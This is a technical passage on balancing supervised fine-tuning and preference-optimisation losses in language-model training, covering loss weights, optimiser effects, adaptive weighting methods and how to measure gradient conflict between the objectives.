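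Raising the loss weight on hardness did not solve the problem. With a weight of 65, which offsets the difference in dataset size, R² was still only 0.724 in the main comparison. This is probably because about 62% of random batches of 32 from the pooled data contain no hardness sample, so the weight has no effect on them. When a sample does appear, its gradient is multiplied by 65, so the network gets rare, large corrections instead of a steady signal. Kang also found that gradient surgery raised the score and took this as evidence of conflict, but removing the opposed part of two gradients changes little when they are almost at right angles.

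The same can happen in a single-stage run with, say, 100,000 example answers and 2,000 preference pairs. Drawing a separate batch from each dataset at every step ensures that the preference objective contributes to every update. But if the two batches are equally large, one pass over the example answers repeats every pair 50 times, which risks overfitting. With 32 example answers and 4 pairs per step, each pair is repeated about six times. Cutting the SFT data is another option, and it often does little harm, since the preference methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested needed little of it. Refusals of harmful requests are often a small share of the data too, and a batch without any gives the model no direct training in refusing.

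## Setting the weight between the objectives

The preference objective may have little influence on the update even when every step includes a preference batch. The usual control for this influence is the preference weight λ, which is easy to misread because it multiplies the loss, while the update depends on the gradient. A loss of ordinary size can have a very small gradient.

### Why λ is not a share of the update

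At any step, the preference objective's share of the summed gradient norms is

share = λ|g_P| / (|g_S| + λ|g_P|)

Suppose the SFT gradient has norm 3.0 and the preference gradient has norm 0.3 before it is multiplied by λ. At λ = 0.1, the preference term's share of the summed gradient norms is 0.03/3.03, or about 1%. At λ = 1, where the two losses have equal weight, its share is about 9%, and it reaches half at λ = 10.

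Even the share doesn't show whether both objectives improve. If the cosine between these two gradients is −0.3, a small step along the combined gradient lowers the preference loss only when λ is above 3, and the SFT loss only when λ is below about 33.

The norms also depend on token averaging. Averaging only the SFT loss, as in the earlier worked example, gives the preference term much more relative weight than averaging both losses. If the preference term's norm of 0.3 came from 200-token responses, averaging cuts it to 0.0015, and its share at λ = 1 drops from 9% to 0.05%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns against averaging for only one of the model and its reference, and against including the prompt's tokens in the sum.

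The share then changes during training because the factor c in DPO's gradient shrinks as the model learns a pair. The table shows how this affects the share if everything else stays the same. In the table, m is the margin, which is the expression inside DPO's σ.

| Margin m | Preference norm | Share at λ = 0.1 | Share at λ = 1 | Share at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
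| 2 | 0.072 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

It is often desirable for the preference objective's share of the gradient to fall during training, since pairs that the model already ranks correctly need little further work. But this means that a λ chosen from the first hundred steps reflects the balance between the objectives only during those steps.

### What Adam changes

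Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m̂ of the gradient and a running average v̂ of its square. It moves the parameter by α m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Dividing by √v̂ cancels the gradient's overall scale, so multiplying the combined loss by 10 barely changes the step. If both objectives share one optimiser, λ still sets their proportions.

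Adam also rescales each parameter's update separately, which can change those proportions. Suppose a two-parameter model has an SFT gradient of (3, 0) and a preference gradient of (0, 0.3). The preference gradient makes up 9% of the summed norms at λ = 1, but Adam moves both parameters equally far if the gradients stay steady. Real gradients overlap and are noisy, so the effect is weaker. Dividing both gradients by Adam's √v̂ before comparing their norms gives a better estimate of the preference objective's share of the update.

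In a DPO-only run, Adam partly makes up for the shrinking factor c, because it divides the update by √v̂, which shrinks along with the gradient. In a combined run, the SFT gradient keeps v̂ large wherever the two gradients overlap, so the preference term's contribution to the update shrinks with c.

Some alternating set-ups keep a separate Adam optimiser for each objective. λ then has almost no effect, because each optimiser cancels the scale of its own loss, as *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) confirmed this in a toy experiment with two tasks that measured depth in different units. Rescaling a loss changed training under plain gradient descent but not under separate Adam optimisers. Teams with such a set-up have to adjust the learning rates or the frequency of each kind of batch instead of λ.

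### The weights people use

Published preference weights differ by a factor of more than 300. The last column of the table gives the effective weight w from the worked example. This weight measures the preference term relative to the SFT term after accounting for β, c and token averaging. The values apply to the start of training and assume 200-token responses, per-token probabilities of 0.1 for ORPO, and β = 0.1 in the first and last rows.

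| Source | Preference loss | λ | w at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolář | DPO | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Hong and colleagues | ORPO | 0.1 to 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | ORPO | 1 | 0.56 |
| *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* | DPO | about 33 | about 330 |

Kolář chose a small λ to keep DPO secondary. If the SFT loss is summed over tokens, as written in the paper, DPO would already have been secondary at λ = 1.

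*Mitigating Mismatch* tried SFT weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03, which converts to a preference weight of about 33. The search stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4, which is typical of a loss averaged over tokens. But equal losses don't imply equal gradients. Under the table's assumptions, w would still have been about 20 at 0.5, so the search may never have reached the region where SFT dominates.

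The two ORPO rows are easier to compare because ORPO averages both terms over tokens. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral, while Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results with 1.0, out of four values. The disagreement may come partly from the tests. When Hong and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 1.0 on Mistral, the model's MT-Bench scores fell in extraction, maths and reasoning but rose in humanities, roleplay and STEM. Gorbatovski and colleagues scored their models on open-ended requests, where a larger λ seems to help. A team whose users mostly need exact answers could reasonably choose a smaller one.

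### β is not a second λ

Write Δ for how much further apart the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are in the model than in its reference. The weighted DPO loss is −λ log σ(βΔ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is

−λβ σ(−βΔ)

At the start Δ is 0, so only the product λβ matters, and a run with λ = 1 and β = 0.1 takes the same first step as one with λ = 10 and β = 0.01. By Δ = 50, the derivative of the preference term with respect to Δ is about −0.0007 in the first run and −0.038 in the second, about 56 times as large. Both λ and β set the strength of the preference term, but β also sets how quickly its gradient shrinks as Δ grows.

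Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the first of these effects on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across a twentyfold range of β, the initial gradient's size was proportional to β to within about 2%. This undermines the common advice that a smaller β lets the model move further from its reference. With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence from the reference rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values the model hardly moved.

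Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple threshold. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once the derivative falls below some tolerance τ. Setting β σ(−βΔ) = τ gives

Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start to have any effect. Δ* is largest near β = 4.6τ and declines as β increases further.

The proposed remedy rescales the loss to remove the factor β from the gradient without changing DPO's optimum. In a combined loss, the same rescaling would be equivalent to replacing λ with λ/β, so it would change the optimum. It could still make a hyperparameter search easier, because λ alone would then set the initial strength of the preference gradient.

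DPO losses from runs with different β are not comparable, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. Such runs can be compared on held-out loss recomputed with one common β, or on ranking accuracy.

Gorbatovski and colleagues, who added a β to ORPO, caution that some codebases use the name "beta" for the loss weight, which is λ here. In such code, copying DPO's usual 0.1 into an ORPO configuration sets the preference weight to 0.1. Setting the value to zero shows which parameter it is. If the total loss then equals the SFT loss, it is the weight, and if the total exceeds the SFT loss by a constant (0.69 times the weight), it is a temperature inside the σ.

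### An older coefficient: InstructGPT

The problem of choosing such a weight is older than DPO, since InstructGPT's mix of reinforcement learning and pretraining text needed one too. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) writes the combined objective as

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ_ptx E[ log π_θ(x) ]

Here L_PPO is the reinforcement learning objective, x is a piece of pretraining text, and training maximises the sum. OpenAI set the coefficient λ_ptx to 27.8. The two terms have different units and gradients, so this value does not mean that pretraining text supplied 97% of the update.

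With pretraining text in the mix, the penalty for drifting from the starting model still needed tuning. Ouyang and colleagues found that its coefficient worked best at about 0.01 to 0.02, and that 0 and 2 both gave poor results. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) reports that too large a value of λ_ptx, the weight on the pretraining text, held back learning from the reward model, while too small a value did little to prevent the loss of existing abilities.

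### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Every λ asks for one particular compromise, and some compromises correspond to no λ at all. Call a model Pareto optimal if no other attainable model is better on one objective without being worse on the other. The losses of all such models form the Pareto front. Suppose that only three models are attainable:

```
Preference
loss
0.60 |  A
0.55 |     .
0.50 |        .
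0.45 |           .     B
0.40 |              .
0.35 |                 .
0.30 |                    .
0.25 |                       .
0.20 |                          C
     +--------------------------------
       1.00           1.25     1.40   SFT loss
```

A, B and C are all Pareto optimal. Minimising L_S + λL_P amounts to sliding a straight line up from the lower left until it touches a point, with λ setting the slope. The line always touches A or C first, because B lies above the dotted line that joins them. B beats A only if λ is above 1.67, and beats C only if λ is below 0.6, so the best model switches directly from A to C at λ = 1. Minimising a fixed weighted sum, called scalarization, has this limit wherever the front bulges away from the lower left. MAXRIGHT, which balances shortfalls instead of minimising their sum, could select B.

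If the losses are convex, as in the simplified language model of Fernando and colleagues, the front has no such bulge. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out when a weighted sum can reach the whole front in one non-convex case, a network of two linear layers whose first layer is shared by k regression tasks. If the shared layer has at least k units, every task can reach its best loss at once, so there is no trade-off. If it has one unit, it must be possible to multiply some of the tasks' best linear predictions, written as vectors, by −1 so that no two have a negative inner product. If it has k − 1 units, the inverse of the matrix of inner products must pass the same test. Hu and colleagues proved that these conditions are sufficient and, under mild assumptions about the shape of the front, necessary.

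With many unrelated tasks, the condition almost never holds. Hu and colleagues tried 100,000 sets of weights on three robot-arm tasks that violated it, and the solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well and the rest did poorly. With two tasks, there is only one inner product, and flipping one sign makes it non-negative if it is negative. The condition therefore always holds, so their theorem gives no reason against summing SFT and one preference loss. The theorem becomes relevant if a team adds a third objective, such as a separate loss for refusals. Language models are not linear, though, so they could have a bulging front even with two objectives.

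Hu and colleagues also describe getting around the limit by choosing at random between two trained networks. Using A and C half the time each gives average losses of 1.20 and 0.40, both lower than B's. This works poorly for an assistant if C follows instructions badly or A is unsafe, because users would get the worse behaviour in half of all conversations.

### Weights that adjust themselves

Instead of searching for λ, a team can let an algorithm adjust it. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, do so by steering the gradient norms. Each objective i has a weight w_i, a weighted gradient norm G_i = w_i|∇L_i| and a target for that norm:

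target_i = Ḡ × r_i^a

Ḡ is the average of the weighted norms. The ratio r_i is the fraction of objective i's initial loss that remains, divided by the average of that fraction over all objectives. An objective that has fallen behind has r_i above 1 and gets a larger target. The exponent a sets how strongly the method corrects differences in progress. After each batch, GradNorm adjusts the weights to reduce Σ|G_i − target_i|, then rescales them to a constant sum so that they don't change the overall learning rate.

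With a = 0, the method aims for equal norms, which in the running example means λ = 10. Suppose the SFT loss has fallen to 80% of its initial value and the preference loss to 40%. With a = 1.5 and unchanged raw norms, the target becomes λ = 3.5 because the preference loss has fallen further.

The choice of GradNorm's parameter *a* is critical because DPO's gradient fades as the model learns. At a margin of 4, the preference norm is 0.011 (see the earlier table), and equal norms would require a λ of about 280. GradNorm would then keep training hard on pairs the model has already learned, undoing the slowdown built into the loss. With *a* = 1.5, the near-zero preference loss offsets this, and the target λ is only about 1.6. Chen and colleagues also report that GradNorm tends to keep raising the weight of a "stuck" task, one that has stopped improving, and preference pairs with unreliable labels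 could well behave like one.

The evidence for GradNorm comes from computer vision. On a dataset of indoor scenes, none of 100 networks with random fixed weights matched GradNorm after the same number of steps. Retraining with weights fixed at GradNorm's average worked nearly as well in most cases, which suggests that GradNorm could be used to find a constant λ.

Uncertainty weighting, from Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, treats each weight as an estimate of how noisy a task is. SFT and DPO both score discrete outcomes, so the version for classification fits them best:

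L = L_S/u_S² + L_P/u_P² + log u_S + log u_P

The model learns the noise levels u_S and u_P along with its other parameters. A noisy task gets less weight, and the logarithms stop the noise levels from growing without limit. In practice the model learns log u², which avoids division by zero.

Setting the derivative with respect to u_S to zero gives u_S² = 2L_S, and likewise for u_P, so the implied preference weight is λ = L_S/L_P. Conveniently, once the noise levels have adjusted, it no longer matters if a loss is multiplied by a constant, as switching from sums to averages does for responses of equal length. But λ grows as the preference loss falls. With an SFT loss of 1.5 and a DPO loss of 0.69, it is about 2.2. If the SFT loss drops to 1.3 and the DPO loss to 0.018, it is about 72. The method would treat a memorised set of pairs as a task with almost no noise. In tests by Chen and colleagues,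 uncertainty weighting similarly raised the weights too fast as the losses fell, and training deteriorated.

### AutoScale: looking for fixed weights in one run

Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, return to fixed weights but choose them during the run. They first trained vision networks with 19 sets of fixed weights and found that, with the better sets, the weighted gradients were similar in size across tasks, and so were the weighted losses. The cosine between gradients did not help identify good weights, because changing the weights does not change the angle.

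AutoScale searches for weights during the first 20% of training. Every 50 steps, it computes the weights that would have best met a chosen criterion, such as equal gradient norms, and trains with them for the next 50. It then averages the last ten estimates and uses that average for the remaining 80% of the run. The table shows the average percentage change in performance relative to training each task separately.

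| Method | CityScapes | NYUv2 | NuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −10.62 | −0.97 | −1.14 |
| Best of 20 searched weights | +1.42 | +6.73 | +0.44 |
| Uncertainty weighting | −5.69 | +3.06 | −0.95 |
| GradNorm | −12.11 | −0.96 | −1.07 |
| AutoScale, equal gradient norms | −0.20 | +5.85 | −0.65 |
| AutoScale, low condition number | +0.03 | +5.67 | +0.37 |

The condition number in the last row is lowest when the weighted gradients are equally long and at right angles. Reweighting cannot change the angle, so for two tasks, minimizing the condition number at any single step gives the same weights as equalizing the gradient norms. NuScenes has two tasks, so the one-point gap between the last two rows on NuScenes probably reflects noise and the details of averaging.

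AutoScale performed nearly as well as a weight search that took 20 runs, while GradNorm did no better than equal weights. All the tasks were in vision, and their losses don't have gradients that shrink toward zero as DPO's does once a pair is learned. In a run with DPO, the exploration phase should end while most pairs are still unlearned, or the fixed weight on the DPO loss will be too high.

### A search procedure

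For two objectives, a short manual search is practical and easier to interpret than an adaptive method. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) suggests that such a search should measure accuracy on each task as well as the likelihood of the chosen responses. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with token-averaged DPO plus an SFT term at weight 0.5 (a preference weight of 2). The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, which looks healthy, but accuracy fell by 30 points at sorting requests into five categories, 3.5 points at writing tool calls, and 0.6 points at extracting fields from financial documents. The study tried only one weight and had no run without the SFT term, so it doesn't show which weight would have been better.

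1. Fix β, the treatment of tokens and the optimiser first. Measure both gradient norms on a few dozen batches at the starting checkpoint, and call the ratio of the SFT norm to the preference norm R.

2. Try λ = 0.1R, 0.3R, R, 3R and 10R, with one seed each. These values give the preference objective starting shares of about 9%, 23%, 50%, 75% and 91%. In the running example they are 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. Add one run for each objective alone, with matched data, to test for negative transfer.

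3. Plot held-out SFT loss against held-out preference loss, with one point per run. Plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, and the preference share over time. Give every task its own curve, including refusals of harmful requests. Save early checkpoints too, because Yuan's sorting task lost most of its accuracy while the margin was still growing from 1 to 3.

4. Read some of the outputs before trusting a sudden drop. At one checkpoint in Yuan's study, exact string matching put extraction accuracy at 61.6%, but accepting equivalent answers such as "1" for "Item 1" raised it to 98.8%.

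5. If the best value lies at the end of the range, extend the range by a factor of three. Otherwise repeat the best two or three values with three seeds each, and retune the learning rate for them.

6. Use about eight seeds for the final choice if the claim is that a task has *not* suffered. Yuan required the 90% confidence interval for the change to lie within 5 points of zero. With the variation between seeds that Yuan saw on extraction (a standard deviation of 2.3 points), three seeds can establish this only if the measured change is below about 1.2 points. Eight seeds can do it for changes up to about 3.5.

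7. Stop when the neighbouring values of λ are no better than the chosen one by more than the variation between seeds. Stop as well if a small change in λ makes the model jump from one extreme to the other. The front may bulge there, and finer steps in λ will not find a compromise, though a different β, better pairs or a method such as MAXRIGHT might.

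## Measuring conflict during training

If a run already logs gradient norms to choose λ, measuring conflict takes little extra computation, since it only adds the inner product of the two gradients. The inner product needs careful interpretation, because even unrelated gradients conflict (have a negative inner product) about half the time, and batch noise can make gradients that really conflict look orthogonal.

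### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside several probe batches for each objective and keep them fixed. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-off?*, used the same 32 examples per objective in every run, so differences between runs could not come from the choice of examples. Refusals of harmful requests need a probe batch of their own, because a mixed batch averages them away.

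2. Every 50 to 100 steps, pause training, switch off dropout (the random disabling of units) and compute one gradient per probe batch. Leave λ out, since it changes a gradient's length but not its direction. For DPO, compute the reference model's log-probabilities on the probe pairs in advance, so that the reference model need not stay in memory for this.

3. For each module, such as one layer's attention or its MLP (the feed-forward part of the layer), record the inner product of the two gradients and their squared norms. Add these numbers over all modules to get the figures for the whole model.

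4. Compute the cosine and the norm ratio at each reading, and the conflict rate over the run. Restore the training gradients before continuing, as Bhandari and colleagues did, so that measuring does not alter the run.

Memory is the main practical obstacle to measuring conflict during training. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A gradient of the 83.9 million LoRA parameters that Bhandari and colleagues trained takes about a third of a gigabyte at 32-bit precision.

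The cosine for the whole model is a weighted sum of the modules' cosines:

cos = Σ_m a_m cos_m, with a_m = |g_S,m| |g_P,m| / (|g_S| |g_P|)

Here g_S,m and g_P,m are the parts of the two gradients that belong to module m. If one half of the network has a cosine of −0.3 and the other half +0.3, and the halves are weighted equally, the overall cosine is 0. If a module's two gradients are small, they can also conflict strongly but barely affect the overall cosine.

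Some papers use "conflict rate" for something other than the share of measured steps, so their rates are not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues divide the network into eight groups of parameters and report the share of groups with a negative cosine at one step. Another version is the share of individual parameters whose two gradient entries have opposite signs.

Adam rescales the gradient before each step, which can change whether the two objectives conflict. Suppose the SFT gradient is g_S = (3, 1) and the preference gradient is g_P = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. If Adam divides the first entry by 4 and leaves the second alone, the preference step follows (−0.25, 2). Its inner product with g_S is +1.25, so the step lowers the SFT loss. The inner product is therefore worth recording both with and without Adam's scaling.

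### Chance levels and noise

If two objectives are unrelated, their gradients are as likely to have a negative inner product as a positive one, so a team should expect a conflict rate of 50%. With few readings, the measured rate varies a lot by chance. Eight independent readings of unrelated gradients include six or more conflicts about 14% of the time. With 100 readings, the standard error is still 5 percentage points.

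The chance level for the cosine is about 1/√d in magnitude, where d is the number of parameters. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and a typical entry is about 1/√d in magnitude. Each entry is the vector's cosine with one coordinate axis, and by symmetry its cosine with any other fixed direction is typically the same size. For 83.9 million parameters, this is about 0.0001.

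That standard is too strict because real gradients don't spread evenly over all the parameters. By that standard, even a cosine of −0.007 is far from random, but if gradients varied evenly over only 10,000 directions, cosines of around 0.01 would arise by chance.

Fixed probe batches remove sampling noise between readings, but any quirk of the sampled batches persists. A pair of batches that happens to have a slightly negative cosine may keep it for the whole run, giving a conflict rate near 100%. Using several batches per objective reduces this risk. Eight SFT batches and eight preference batches, for example, give 64 cosines per reading.

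The same batches also provide the most useful baseline, which is the cosine between two batches of the *same* objective. Write μ for the gradient over the whole dataset and s² for the average squared distance of one example's gradient from μ. For two separate batches of n examples, the cosine is roughly

|μ|² / (|μ|² + s²/n)

If s² is 1,000 times |μ|² and n is 32, the expected cosine between the gradients of two SFT batches is about 0.03, so they would look almost unrelated even though they serve the same objective. If the SFT and preference gradients were both this noisy, a true cosine of −0.5 between them would be measured as about −0.016.

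A simple correction divides by the baselines:

corrected cosine = cos_SP / √(cos_SS × cos_PP)

The subscripts give the objectives of the two batches. Suppose the average cosine between objectives is −0.02, the SFT baseline is 0.10 and the preference baseline is 0.04. The corrected cosine is then −0.32, which is a substantial conflict. If a baseline is close to 0, the batches are too small to show whether the objectives conflict, and dividing by it magnifies the noise.

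### A one-step test

The inner product predicts how a small step on one objective changes the other's loss. This prediction is easy to check directly with the kind of trial step that Fifty and colleagues use to measure affinity between tasks. After saving the parameters, one takes a step of size α along the preference gradient alone, recomputes the SFT loss on its probe batch, and restores the parameters. One then repeats the procedure with a step along the SFT gradient and the preference loss on its own probe batch.

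To second order, the change in the SFT loss is

ΔL_S ≈ −α (g_S · g_P) + ½ α² (g_P · H_S g_P)

H_S is the matrix of second derivatives of the SFT loss, so the last term measures curvature along the preference step. Two trial steps are enough to separate this term from the first-order term. If the loss changes by d₁ with a step of α and by d₂ with a step of α/2, the first-order part of d₁ is 4d₂ − d₁ and the curvature part is 2d₁ − 4d₂.

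Suppose the SFT loss rises by 0.010 after the full step and by 0.002 after the half step. For the full step, the first-order part is −0.002 and the curvature part is +0.012. The gradients agree, but the loss still rises because the step is too large for the curvature. A lower learning rate would help, whereas gradient surgery would have nothing to remove.

The test should use 32-bit weights, because a small step can be rounded away in 16-bit precision. It should also include one trial with the update Adam would make. For that trial, the first-order prediction is the inner product of g_S with Adam's update.

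### No measurement yet for SFT and DPO

Searches found no study that tracked the angle between the SFT and DPO gradients in a single joint run. In the closest work, on gradient entanglement, Yuan and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses under DPO.

Their quantity converts into the missing one when SFT trains on the chosen response of the same pair. Let ρ be the cosine between g_w and g_l, and let k be |g_l|/|g_w|. The cosine between the SFT and DPO steps is then

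(1 − kρ) / √(1 + k² − 2kρ)

With ρ = 0.8, this is +0.32 if the gradients are equally long, 0 if the rejected one is 1.25 times as long, and −0.45 if it is twice as long, as in the earlier worked example. A team with one shared dataset can therefore learn a lot from three numbers per pair, but this shortcut isn't available with separate datasets.

All other evidence on conflict in such runs comes from related cases, such as training on two preference objectives, combining SFT with reinforcement learning, or training models that handle both text and images.

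### Forgetting at right angles

The most thorough study of preference objectives is by Bhandari and colleagues, whose result on helpfulness and harmlessness came up earlier. They ran two-stage DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four pairs of objectives, training each pair in both orders. During the second stage, they compared the current training gradient with the first objective's gradient on a fixed batch.

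The table gives the mean cosine and the model's accuracy on the first objective after each stage. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the model favours the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

| Dataset | Order | Cosine | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless, helpful | −0.004 | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | helpful, harmless | −0.007 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
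| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, coherence | 0.000 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, verbosity | −0.002 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, helpful | −0.003 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, harmless | +0.028 | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | instructions, honesty | +0.004 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, instructions | −0.001 | 82.4 | 84.1 |

The cosines hardly distinguish the runs that lost accuracy from those that improved. The run with the best-aligned gradients, with a cosine of +0.028, lost 9.9 points of accuracy, while a run with a cosine of −0.001 gained 1.7. Across the eight runs, the rank correlation between the cosine and the change in accuracy is about 0.24.

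The most telling case is UltraFeedback, where the gradient cosine was near zero even though the objectives plainly helped each other. Training on instruction-following alone raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%, and training on honesty alone raised instruction-following accuracy to 85.8%. On HH-RLHF, the objectives hurt each other. Training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness accuracy to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%. Both effects appeared in the first stage, before the team measured gradients.

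The strength of the training signal seems to explain more. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, the harmlessness margin reached 14.1 after one stage, compared with 0.9 in HH-RLHF, and did not shrink during the helpfulness training that followed. When helpfulness was trained first, the average helpfulness margin doubled during harmlessness training even as accuracy fell, so an average margin can rise while many individual pairs get worse.

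When harmlessness followed helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the damage also varied across pairs. It was greatest in the quarter with the largest helpfulness margins and averaged zero in the quarter with the smallest.

Bhandari and colleagues call their evidence against direct opposition suggestive. They measured gradients only for LoRA parameters, with just five to eight readings per run. They also ran the stages in sequence, so the data cannot show how the objectives would interact in a joint run. The study had no same-objective baseline to correct for noise. If two batches of helpfulness pairs had a cosine of only 0.01, and harmlessness pairs were as noisy, a reading of −0.007 between the objectives would become −0.7 after correction.

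A subtler problem is that the probe loss used the model at the start of stage 2 as its reference. This reset every margin to zero, so pairs the model had already learned counted as much as pairs it had not. The probe gradient was therefore not the gradient of the loss that stage 1 had minimised.

The team also checked whether stage 2 moved the LoRA weights back against the direction of stage 1, and again found that the two directions were at right angles. This is weak evidence, because the "direction of stage 1" was mostly the random starting point. LoRA multiplies two small matrices, one of which starts out random. At the size used here, the usual random starting values alone have a norm of about 48.9. The norms after stage 1 were between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run, whether training took 58 steps or 875.

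### Severe conflict or a coin toss?

In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied SFT itself. They compared it with reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers and describe the interference between the two as severe and persistent, though their figures look different when compared with the levels expected by chance.

The main comparison uses two public models, both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. Subtracting the original parameters from each model's parameters gives two lists of changes, called task vectors. The two vectors had opposite signs for 44.91% of parameters. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues interpret this as nearly half the model receiving contradictory updates.

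Two unrelated vectors would have opposite signs on 50% of their entries. If the entries follow a bivariate normal distribution, the share of opposite signs is arccos(cosine)/π, so 44.91% corresponds to a cosine of about +0.16, which is mild agreement. The share might also be below 50% because some parameters didn't change. If 10% of the entries were zero in either vector, unrelated vectors would have opposite signs on 45%.

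The paper also tracks a "gradient conflict ratio" over the first 100 steps of a joint run. Its ten-step averages stay between 0.499 and 0.513. The paper doesn't define the ratio, but it is probably the share of parameters whose two gradient entries have opposite signs. It can't be a share of steps, because each ten-step average would then be a multiple of 0.1. Under the same assumption as before, the overall average of 0.505 corresponds to a cosine of −0.016. Unrelated gradients would produce a ratio that stays near one half throughout.

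The SFT task vector was also about 30 times as long as the one from reinforcement learning. Task vectors measure total weight change, so this doesn't show that SFT's gradients are 30 times as long. Under Adam, total weight change depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps. For the models it trained itself, the team used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, a 50-fold difference.

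However, reinforcement learning with an added SFT loss averaged 40.1% on six maths benchmarks, lower than SFT alone (44.1%) or reinforcement learning alone (45.5%). SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 48.2%. A conflict ratio at chance level does not show that gradient conflict caused the joint run's lower score. The weight on the SFT loss and the shared learning rate are at least as likely to have caused it.

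Their proposed solution is to train the two models separately and merge them, with a method called DoTS:

1. In each task vector, keep the 30% of entries with the largest changes, set the rest to zero, and rescale the vector to its original length.
2. Choose 64 questions, without answers, on which the two models are neither hopelessly inconsistent nor all equally sure.
3. Add the two vectors to the original model with separate weights between 0 and 2. Try 100 combinations and favour those whose repeated answers agree with each other, while checking that the text stays fluent.

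The merged model averaged 49.3%, about the same as LUFFY, a joint method that scored 49.2%. The search took 20 GPU-hours, by the paper's estimate about 3% of the compute that training-based methods use, but that excludes training the two models being merged.

The DoTS results are weak evidence of severe conflict. Adding the two unpruned task vectors with weights of 1 gave a score of 47.8%, higher than either model alone. With tuned weights, skipping pruning lowered the score only from 49.3% to 49.1%.

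The pruning figures also need care, because an SFT entry set to zero can't disagree with anything. In a separate measurement, the team kept the top 10% of the reinforcement learning vector and varied the share of the SFT vector it kept. Disagreement fell from 48.33% with the full SFT vector to 7.1% with its top 10%. If the two selections were independent, only 10% of the kept reinforcement learning entries would overlap with kept SFT entries, and chance disagreement would be 5%.

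On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, SFT alone scored 23.5%, DPO alone 28.1%, and a DoTS merge of the two 30.3%. An SFT model and a DPO model can therefore merge well, at least when both learned maths from the same collection of problems. The experiment did not include a joint SFT and DPO run for comparison, and it did not test refusals.

### Conflict inside single modules

Two objectives' gradients can conflict in parts of a model even when their cosine over the whole model is near zero. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) looked for such conflict in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained with reinforcement learning on maths, code, question answering and creative writing. In a joint run, the cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero, but some attention and MLP modules showed steady conflict and others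 steady agreement.

The module cosines were also small, and the authors treat them only as a hint. Picking the worst of several dozen modules after the fact will always produce something that looks like a conflict. A team can guard against this by using the first half of the readings to pick modules and the second half to check them.

The team measured the gradient cosines in the joint run, but the large drop in maths accuracy that prompted the study occurred when the model was trained on the four subjects one after another. In that sequential run, maths accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.9% after question answering and to 57.7% after creative writing. In the joint run, it reached 64.8%, only two points below a model trained on maths alone.

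Ding and colleagues explain the drop with curvature. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the change in the maths loss is exactly

g · δ + ½ δ · H̄ δ

where g is the maths gradient before the move and H̄ is an average of the second derivatives along the way. As noted earlier, g is small near a minimum, so the damage can come mainly from how steeply the loss curves along δ.

The researchers undid part of the question-answering update to test whether the damage to maths accuracy was concentrated in a small part of the network. They ranked MLP neurons by how active they were on both subjects, how much question answering had changed them, and how strongly the two subjects' weight changes opposed each other. Reverting the top 1.3% of units recovered 20.4% of the lost maths accuracy. Reverting randomly chosen neurons recovered none, and leaving opposition out of the ranking cut the recovery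 to 9.6%. Including attention units and reverting 9.8% of all units recovered 57.4%, with little effect on question answering.

Local opposition between weight changes therefore seems to give some information that the overall cosine misses. The curvature explanation is less certain. At the end of the maths stage, the maths loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as steeply along the reverted direction as along comparable random ones, but this curvature turned negative later in training. All of these results come from single runs.

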